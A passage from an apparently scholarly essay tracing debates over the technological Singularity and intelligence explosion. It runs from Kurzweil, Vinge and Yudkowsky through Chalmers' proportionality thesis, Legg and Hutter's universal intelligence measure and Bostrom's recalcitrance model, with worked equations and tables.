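The first equation gives a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than an exponential but has no singularity. The second goes to infinity at t = 1.57. At t = 1 the second curve is still lower, at 4.8 compared with 5.6 for the first. At t = 1.5 the first has reached 33 and the second 1.3 million. A researcher with noisy measurements up to t = 1 could hardly tell which equation was right, and the theory of invention does not determine whether the logarithm should be squared.

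Finney raised a more basic objection in the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*. He argued that knowledge probably can't keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and growing numbers of computers and people become harder to coordinate. Someone replied that a more serious problem was that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. This is a little unfair to Solomonoff and Moravec, who, as Ord points out, included AI labour in the research loop long before recent economics-inspired models did. But their equations were thought experiments. They showed that such a loop can produce an infinity under mild-looking assumptions, and left open whether those assumptions hold.

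### Kurzweil's Singularity without an infinity

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to make the word famous, but he meant something different by it. His "law of accelerating returns" is a claim about the evolution of both living things and technology, which he regards as a continuation of biological evolution. According to Sandberg, each stage of evolution produces more capable methods for the next stage to use, so progress is exponential. As the process becomes more effective, it also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth rises. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, and a new method then continues the growth.

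*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) gives the mathematics of the feedback loop in computing. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Moravec's loop is almost the same, but each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding to it, so computing power becomes infinite in a finite time.

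Kurzweil needed growth faster than exponential because his data showed computing power doubling every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. His model therefore includes resources that grow exponentially on their own, which makes the overall growth double exponential. Sandberg pointed out that it isn't clear why resources should grow at a fixed rate when knowledge makes the economy richer. If they respond to knowledge at all, the feedback is stronger and the model generally goes to infinity, so Kurzweil avoids a mathematical singularity only by leaving that response out.

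He had an independent reason for wanting to avoid it. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said it was hard to justify assuming that knowledge grows at a rate equal to its size raised to a power above 1. He thought a rate equal to its size times the logarithm of its size was more reasonable, and argued this from the value of a network. If the number of users doubles, twice as many people benefit, but the value to each rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Growth from a thousand users to a million then multiplies the total value by 2,000. If the total value rose with the square of the number of users instead, it would grow a millionfold. Kurzweil thought that data might justify a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

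The last step doesn't prove as much as he wanted, because an equation that ends in infinity can still fit the data well up to the point where it fails. The network argument is also only an analogy, since the value of the internet to its users differs from the rate at which engineers learn to build computers.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), quoted in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a coming period, rather than a point, when technology will change so fast, and affect people so deeply, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". This definition contains no equation and doesn't mention machine intelligence. Yet in *So what is the singularity?* (2005), Kurzweil says that non-biological intelligence will match human intelligence within a quarter of a century and then soar past it. He evidently expected this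 to coincide with the transformation in his definition, but it is a separate claim, about minds rather than the pace of change.

Kurzweil also rejected Vinge's wall. In the 2002 exchange, Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits), offered him three definitions of the Singularity: a horizon past which we can say nothing useful, a runaway of AI systems that leaves people behind, or a "surge" of fast but continuous change. More expected the surge. Kurzweil agreed that his laws implied at least a surge, and said that a wall would require infinite change. This misreads Vinge, whose wall requires only a large gap in intelligence. Kurzweil also expected people to enhance themselves as they went, so that somebody would always be able to follow what was happening.

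A plain exponential has no "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil says slow growth becomes explosive. Every stretch of the curve has the same shape after rescaling, and the bend that people see on a graph moves when somebody changes the axes. If change is merely exponential, there is no mathematical reason to call any particular period the Singularity, so the dates have to come from something else, such as when machines match people. Kurzweil's double exponential does change shape over time, but it has no natural threshold either.

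### Attempts to sort the meanings

Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that the different uses had been mixed into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from the past | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
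| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the future after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits |

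Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Anyone making this forecast is trying to outguess a superhuman mind, which is impossible according to the strong event horizon claim. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, in which progress would depart from Moore's law as soon as machines took over the work. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, because the intelligence explosion claim predicts a surge towards physical limits after superhuman minds exist.

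He was right about this, but the contradiction arises only if someone extends the curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. A forecaster could use a smooth curve to estimate when those machines will arrive without predicting what they will do next. Vinge did this in 1993, when he used the trend in hardware to estimate the date and said that what followed could not be predicted.

Sandberg's longer list has nine meanings, some of which have little to do with AI. The table groups them by whether they include a feedback loop.

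| Role of the loop | Meanings in Sandberg's list |
|---|---|
| Part of the meaning | Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion |
| A possible cause of the growth | Accelerating change; infinite progress; an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow; a complexity disaster, where growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and instability until a crisis |
| Not needed | The emergence of superintelligence; a phase transition to a new form of organisation; a prediction horizon |

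The last row matters most for anyone who thinks of the Singularity as a runaway, because it shows superintelligence emerging without a feedback loop. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. People barely notice the machines while they are far below human level. When the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range and keep improving, the change feels sudden even though their progress hasn't accelerated.

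Amnon Eden and colleagues, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), offered a three-part scheme in which some quantity accelerates until it causes a discontinuity. The scheme is useful because a speaker has to name the quantity and the discontinuity and explain why one leads to the other. Kurzweil can name computing power per dollar as the quantity, but he describes a smooth surge, which makes it hard to say where the discontinuity comes. Vinge can name the discontinuity, which is the failure of our models, but he has no measure of the intelligence that is supposed to cause it. The linear takeover doesn't fit the scheme because nothing in it accelerates.

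### Whether to drop the word

Sandberg reports that some critics wanted people to avoid the term because writers kept conflating events that are likely, but not certain, to happen together. Others disliked its overtones. Max More feared that talk of a sudden break in all the rules would attract people who wanted salvation, and Yudkowsky complained that many readers took away only a vague prophecy from "crazy nerds". Danaylov collected sixteen definitions, left a seventeenth blank for the reader, and concluded that people use the term to show or hide their ignorance.

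A milder proposal in the 1998 debate was to speak of a "horizon" instead. Michael Lorrey argued there that people would see further as they became more intelligent, so the Singularity would always lie ahead of them. Vinge granted that someone who became superhuman might see it that way, but he kept the word "Singularity" because a horizon suggests that the same person travels towards it and arrives. He compared the change to an embryo becoming a child, where it seems odd to say that the embryo has moved on to better things.

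A defender of the word can reply that ambiguity is no reason to abandon it, since "bank" also has several meanings, and that speakers need only say which Singularity they mean. This works well for some disputes. Sullivan argued that the Singularity has in one sense already happened, because firms and markets accomplish things no single mind could grasp. Sandberg cites a study by D. J. LePoire that fitted an S-shaped curve to progress in physics and put its midpoint in 1925, which would put the Singularity in physics, in the inflexion-point sense, about a century ago. Vinge's superhuman machines were still in the future when Sullivan and Sandberg wrote. These three claims can all be true because they use different senses of the word, and once each speaker has named a sense, any remaining disagreement is about the facts.

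Specifying one meaning of "Singularity" also limits the evidence for it, because evidence for one meaning may not count for another. Sandberg thinks that long historical records of growth can bear on accelerating change but probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. A century of faster computers therefore cannot prove that an intelligence explosion will happen, though much of the word's persuasive power came from blurring accelerating change with an intelligence explosion. The record may help to estimate when suitable hardware will exist, but whether machines can then improve themselves at an increasing rate needs a separate argument.

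Choosing one sense of "Singularity" does not make the term precise if that sense is itself vague. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of change "so rapid" that it transforms life, but he does not say how rapid, and people who lived through the Industrial Revolution might have thought that their own period qualified. A definition based on a prediction horizon must also specify who is predicting what, because even a stock market is unpredictable in some respects and quite predictable in others.

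*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* lists Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the critics Hanson invited to an email debate. To keep the debate focused, Hanson asked everyone to discuss only Vinge's meaning of "singularity", but many preferred their own. When Vinge restated his view, Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans, not how soon superhumans would come or how fast things would change afterwards.

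Hanson meant this as a complaint, but a thin definition is useful because it lets two people agree on what the event is while they disagree about its speed, as with Vinge's soft and hard takeoffs. But it also leaves out the runaway feedback loop, so anyone who expects one has to argue for it separately. Yudkowsky made a similar demand in 2007, when he objected that an older definition of the Singularity, as the moment when technology develops fastest, had no premises or consequences and so was not yet a thesis.

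Dropping the word would therefore do little harm, since most of its useful senses already have clearer names. "Intelligence explosion" is the one that refers to the feedback loop, and it makes clear what kind of event is meant. It also identifies intelligence as the thing that explodes, but none of these classifications explains what intelligence is or how to measure a doubling of it.

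## 2007 to 2013: can intelligence be defined so that the argument works?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out to make Good's argument precise enough that anyone who rejects it has to say which step they reject. He uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, whether or not anything goes to infinity, and starts with three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

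1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. The term doesn't cover everything that might prevent superintelligence, because if it did, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

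He has two arguments for step 1. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Step 2 requires engineers to build the AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving babies does not make the babies more intelligent. Copying brains may not be either, because beyond a certain point, improving the copy only makes it more faithful to the original brain, not more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer.

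Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. For most of the article he supposes that some measure gives every system a number. The measure covers only behaviour, so a machine can score highly whether or not it is conscious. Running the same mind faster does not raise its score. A ranking would be enough to define AI and AI+, but not AI++, because that definition compares the gap between mouse and human with the gap between human and machine, and a ranking does not show the size of gaps.

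### The proportionality thesis

Good left open whether each machine's gain over the last would persist or shrink toward zero. Chalmers requires a minimum gain at each step. He calls the first AI+ AI₁, its creator AI₀, and the difference in intelligence between them δ. Each later machine in the chain must be created by the previous one and be more intelligent than it by at least δ. If every machine in the chain has such a successor, there will eventually be superintelligence. For instance, if δ is a ratio of 1.1 and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the 49th machine is superintelligent.

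The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that McDermott had overlooked the definition, which rules out increases smaller than δ. That is correct, but the definition does not guarantee that such machines will exist. The argument still requires that each machine can build a successor at least δ better than itself. Chalmers supports this with the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

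A simple model shows how close to true the thesis has to be. Suppose a designer with intelligence G can at best build a machine with intelligence cGᵖ. People have G = 1, so c is the intelligence of the first machine they build. The thesis holds if p is at least 1. If p is lower, the intelligence of successive machines approaches a ceiling of c^(1/(1−p)).

| Exponent p | Ceiling if the first gain is 10% | Ceiling if the first gain is 100% |
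|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 1,024 |
| 0.98 | 117 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1 | none | none |

With a first gain of 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase requires p to be about 0.98 or more, so even a slight shortfall stops the explosion. With a first gain of 100 per cent, a p of about 0.85 is enough. Superintelligence could therefore arrive even if the thesis is false. Chalmers allows for this by requiring the thesis to hold only for some suitable class of systems and for enough generations.

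Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation. His example is that Turing and an average person differ relatively little in their capacity to design things, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing. The example suggests that small differences between designers can decide whether something gets built at all, which is a separate question from how intelligent the product is. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and the philosopher David Thorstad later criticised the thesis partly on this ground.

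A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the reasoning by applying it to teaching. A superteacher would be a teacher, taught by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this. Chalmers points out that we may be unable to produce a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the human brain limits what teaching can do. He thinks a defender can argue that designing AI differs in these respects. Perhaps it does, but then the conclusion depends on those differences rather than on the form of Good's argument.

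The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, since steady percentage gains on one measure become shrinking percentage gains on its logarithm. Chalmers concedes that any measure on which his argument succeeds can almost certainly be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. Those intuitions are reasonably firm about mice and people, but it is much less clear that anyone has intuitions about what being 10 per cent more intelligent than Einstein would mean.

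### An explosion without intelligence

Since many people deny that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that replaces it with two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. H is a capacity we care about. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and a large enough rise in G always produces some rise in H, then both will explode, absent defeaters. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

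This is an improvement because people must say what they expect to explode. An explosion in programming ability need not bring an explosion in science, in making peace or in happiness. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness, though a good designer might create happy systems without being happy. He also warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

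The link between G and H can be very weak. Suppose G grows by 10 per cent a generation and H rises by one point whenever G grows tenfold. If H starts at 1, it takes 2,392 generations to reach 100. Chalmers's premises are all true in this case, and H eventually passes any given level, but few people would call this growth an explosion.

Measurement is a bigger problem. In Chalmers's formal version, a number measures a capacity if it puts systems in the right order. He adds in brackets that one might also require degrees of the number to match degrees of the capacity. Whether the argument works can depend on this extra requirement. Suppose the first program in a chain solves half the tasks in some large collection, and each program writes a successor that fails on half as many tasks as it does. The success rates are 50, 75, 87.5 per cent and so on, approaching 100. On this measure the gains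 shrink and the proportionality thesis fails. We could instead measure the average number of tasks per failure, which goes 2, 4, 8 and keeps doubling. Both measures rank every program identically, but programming ability explodes only on the second.

So the argument can do without a general measure of intelligence, but it still needs a meaningful scale for G and another for H. After one of Chalmers's talks, the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) complained that he had connected an unspecified quantity, G, to unspecified capacities through an unspecified mathematical function. The article he published the next year carefully defines the relations between G and H but doesn't supply the scales.

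### Why IQ is the wrong scale

Chalmers writes of a machine that is "10% more intelligent", which has no meaning on the IQ scale that many readers will think of. Psychologists score an IQ test by comparing a person with a sample of the population. By convention, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. Going from 100 to 110 moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 75th percentile. The score rises by 10 per cent only because psychologists chose 100 as the average. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would go from 500 to 567, a rise of 13 per cent.

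The scale also ends just above the human range. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the top scorer among the eight billion people now alive would score about 195, and only one person in roughly 75 billion would reach 200. A machine that outperforms everybody has no percentile among people, so no score describes how far ahead it is.

Hanson argued that the conclusion about AI++ was too weak to be significant, partly because average IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add perhaps 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best. An average person would then score as high as the top one in a billion today. But that score is only a rank, and we can't work out from it how much better such a person would be at designing computers.

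Psychologists who defend a general factor of intelligence, often called g, note that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Even if they are right about people, the pattern may not extend to machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes AI as superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, with surprising errors even where it excels, and concludes that any reduction of general intelligence to one linear quantity would be arbitrary. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls this kind of view pluralism and contrasts it with realism, the view that intelligence is a single capacity measurable in every system.

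### A formula for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt at a realist measure of intelligence. They reviewed dozens of informal definitions, including the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure, which they thought less facetious than it sounds. They then defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this definition mathematically.

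An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If they are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, problem or test will fit this framework, because whoever designs the environment decides what earns a reward.

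An agent's intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. It could be a program or a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
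- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of length halves it.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The cap on total reward replaces a discount rate. With a discount of 5 per cent per turn, an agent has no reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and whatever the horizon, some task requires planning further ahead. Under the cap, each environment determines how much early success is worth, so quick learners do well in some environments and patient explorers in others.

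A toy version with two environments shows the effect of the weights. If the simple environment has K = 2 and the complicated one has K = 5, their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one scores 0.203. An agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 scores 0.156, although it has mastered the complicated environment.

In the full formula, the weights fall so steeply that an environment that takes 30 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a billion. If the task of designing a computer chip takes thousands of bits to describe, success at it barely affects the score. The score also depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another one changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a ten-bit change alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which can easily reverse the order of two agents.

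Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. It does seem a strange use of the rule. An agent trying to understand its surroundings may be wise to prefer simple explanations, but it doesn't follow that success in simple surroundings should count for more.

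Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the value without ever reaching it. They therefore worked on an approximation. They thought that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would lack reliable ways to measure progress.

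### What can explode on a scale that stops at 1

No agent can score above 1 on Legg and Hutter's measure, and this limit matters more here than the formula's practical difficulties. The measure uses programs written so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality, a standard theorem, implies that the weights 2^(−K(μ)) then add up to at most 1. No agent can expect a reward above 1 in any environment, so its weighted total cannot exceed 1 either. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, though computers can approximate it.

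Intelligence therefore cannot grow without limit on this scale. If the cleverest person scored 0.5, machines could improve on that score by 10 per cent seven times, reaching 0.974, but an eighth such improvement would exceed the maximum of 1. A machine could score a hundred times as much as that person only if the person scored 0.01 or less. Nobody knows what a person would score, or therefore how much higher a machine could score.

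This rules out a literal infinity, which Chalmers never required and which he thinks physics would prevent anyway, but it still allows machines far better than us. A score that goes from 0.9 to 0.99 has risen by only 10 per cent, but its shortfall from 1 has shrunk by nine tenths, and for some purposes the shortfall is what matters, as with the programs that fail half as often each time. The bound is a property of the scale, and we can't infer from it how much more a machine near the top could do.

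Speed doesn't count on this scale. The agent and the environment take turns, with no limit on how long the agent takes to move, so a machine that does the same thing a million times faster gets the same score, and a pure speed explosion would leave Υ unchanged.

Hutter returned to the subject in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, part of a journal symposium on Chalmers's argument. According to Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the symposium, Hutter argued for a speed explosion and concluded that the meaning of "intelligence explosion" will remain unclear until universal intelligence is better defined. This is a substantial concession, because Hutter co-wrote the best-known formal definition. He also doubted that anyone would see the event clearly. He imagined a society of superintelligent systems interacting in a virtual world, where participants might not notice that they had entered a singularity,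 though the outside world would seem to them to slow to a crawl. Outsiders might miss it too, because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

Chalmers agreed that the line between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought it would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice, even if its algorithms were no better than ours. He suggested distinguishing faster hardware from better algorithms, then stipulating which counts as "intelligence". That is sensible, but it means that whether an event is an intelligence explosion can depend on the definition chosen.

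### Optimisation and the returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence differently, usually as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a game towards positions in which it had won, even against Garry Kasparov, but it could do this only in chess. A human engineer can look at a beehive and a beaver dam and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but people get results faster and with less computation. On this account, a more intelligent system can steer towards a smaller set of the possible outcomes, in more domains and with fewer resources.

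Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, similarly proposed defining intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. This definition fits poorly with an intelligence explosion, because an AI that buys ten times as many servers and achieves five times as much becomes less intelligent by this measure, although it is plainly more powerful. Yudkowsky expects acquiring more hardware to be one of the main ways an AI grows. Unlike Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores resources but specifies a weight for every environment, Muehlhauser's does not specify how to weight different domains, so it may not settle which of two systems with different strengths is more intelligent.

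Yudkowsky doubts that his own definition suits the subject, because the size of the target in a space of possibilities has little direct connection with anything in the historical record. He prefers to ask about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI can do if it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

He illustrates this with a real nuclear pile, which Turing had used only as a comparison. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Each neutron led on average to k = 1.0006 further neutrons, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released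 immediately had given k = 1.0006 on their own, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. An explosion therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory gets its return late, while one that rewrites its own software may get it almost at once.

Yudkowsky sets out three cases. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. If 1,000 units of thought yield the natural logarithm of 1,000, which is about 6.908 units, then reinvesting them raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In an intelligence explosion, the prompt return is well above 1. He supports this case by arguing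 that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, and an AI could. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*.

This is a better question than "How intelligent is it?" because it concerns how one round of improvement affects the next, which Good left out. For a pile, k is well defined because neutrons are all alike and physicists can count them. For AI, we would need a single unit for both what goes into a round and what comes out, but a new algorithm, a faster chip and a better theory aren't measured in the same unit.

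Whether chess programs point to a fizzle depends on the unit used to measure their skill. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power makes a given chess program search deeper by equal steps, and its Elo rating seems to rise by equal steps too. That looks like a fizzle in rating points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same steps are constant percentage gains on the more basic measure behind it, which sounds much more promising. Anyone who predicts a fizzle from chess therefore has to explain why rating points are the right unit.

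### The objections of 2012

Several contributors to the symposium saw problems with the concept of intelligence beyond the lack of a scale. According to Awret, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen held that a brain does more than process symbols and can't be separated from its surroundings. He expected an AI confined to a virtual world to be much less capable. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn argued that information inherently depends on context, which makes the definition of intelligence harder to improve.

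Chalmers took Heylighen to be worried that AI would lack a body, and Nunn that it would lack a culture. He replied that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information-processing. If a body and a culture are essential, he said, engineers can give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values would slow the explosion until it levelled off. Chalmers pointed out that Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, which an AI could have.

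This answers the claim that machines can't be intelligent, but it is a weaker answer to Nunn's point about definitions. If what a system can do depends on its context, one machine may do better in a laboratory and another in a marketplace. Even if both had bodies and cultures, we still wouldn't know which was more intelligent or by how much, and the amplification step depends on knowing both. The version with G and H helps somewhat, because one can choose a capacity for a particular setting, such as programming on a particular kind of computer. The explosion then has to stay within that setting, or someone has to show that the capacity transfers.

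Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, complained that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". If the reasoning were sound, he wrote, the singularity would already exist, because superintelligent beings would run a great many simulated worlds and we would probably be living in one. Prinz added that our creators would probably destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like a batch job left overnight, and so would pose little danger to their creators. If a catastrophe did come first, it would count as a defeater and the conditional conclusion would survive. Prinz also questioned whether general intelligence is a coherent concept, but Chalmers's reply does not address this.

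The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still matter enormously. This is a good reply, and anyone who picks a specific capacity and defends the choice can make it. But making it means giving up the claim that the explosion is about one natural quantity called intelligence.

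Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis or the structure of the space of possible minds. He thought the success of his argument might depend largely on those two issues.

### Asking about fire before defining it

Yudkowsky argues that people can discuss an intelligence explosion without first defining intelligence. Early scientists could ask why fire is hot without knowing what fire is. Defining it as "the release of phlogiston" would have built a wrong theory into the definition, so it would have been wiser to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. He suggests doing the same with intelligence, by pointing to whatever comes out of brains and enables people to play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from lights in the sky. Muehlhauser likewise defends imprecise working definitions, with examples from the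 development of self-driving cars.

The reply works against attempts to disprove an explosion by definition. Yudkowsky mentions Mahoney, who defined self-improvement as an increase in the complexity of an isolated program, measured by the length of its shortest description. This complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But an AI could invent powerful technologies without any such increase, and real machines are not isolated. Selmer Bringsjord argued in the symposium that no ordinary computer could build a machine of a mathematically higher class, and so AI++ was out of reach. Chalmers observed that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same class, in which case a machine could be far more intelligent than Einstein and still belong to it.

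A thing can be real before anyone can define it, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if people had never agreed on what intelligence was. But the proportionality thesis is a claim about ratios, so testing it requires a scale of intelligence with a true zero. Similarly, people knew that some fires were hotter than others long before they had thermometers, but they couldn't have tested a law about what happens when a fire becomes 10 per cent hotter until they had a temperature scale with a true zero.

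Pointing at achievements has its own risks, because a system may match an achievement without having general, self-improving intelligence. One of Yudkowsky's examples of something that would obviously count, whatever our definitions, was a program that worked on its own code for a week, then solved protein structure prediction and used the solution to build molecular machines. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the prediction of single protein structures, but human researchers had designed it for that one task, and it did not rewrite itself.

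Yudkowsky considered finding good definitions of terms such as "cognitive reinvestment" part of the open problem. In the meantime, he thought it might be wiser to reason about forms of growth more directly related to quantities we can observe. He wanted people to write down curves for the return on investment, so that each side could state formally which underlying models of growth it thinks the historical record has ruled out.

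## From 2014: Bostrom, Chollet and Thorstad dispute whether intelligence could keep accelerating

Nick Bostrom wrote down a curve of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His model has one equation:

dI/dt = O/R

I is the intelligence of a system. O is "optimisation power", the effort that people or machines put into improving the system, weighted by quality. R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes recalcitrance more exactly as the optimisation power needed to add one unit of intelligence.

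Feedback begins when a machine does part of the work of improving itself, and Bostrom calls the point at which it does most of that work the "crossover". A very useful machine may still be far from this point. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the example of Google making web searches 10 per cent faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. For the feedback to be strong, the product would have to help with nearly everything its makers do.

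### Infinity in eighteen months

Bostrom's worked example starts from a constant amount of human effort that doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law combined with better software. Under steady doubling, each month adds more units of capacity than the month before. If the effort hasn't changed, each unit must be taking less of it, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom then lets the machine contribute effort in proportion to its intelligence. If c is the human effort and we choose units in which the machine's effort equals I, the equation becomes:

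dI/dt = (c + I)I

Time is measured from the point where I = c, when people and the machine contribute equally. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting value just before 18 months, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Moravec's third case from 1999, in which people and computers both add to knowledge, leads to the same equation.

The result depends heavily on recalcitrance. In the table, all three cases start at the same speed and use the same rule for effort.

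| Recalcitrance after the start | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

Someone who timed only the first doubling would see a difference of a few months. Benthall (2017) gives the general version in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but if recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth becomes linear and there is no explosion.

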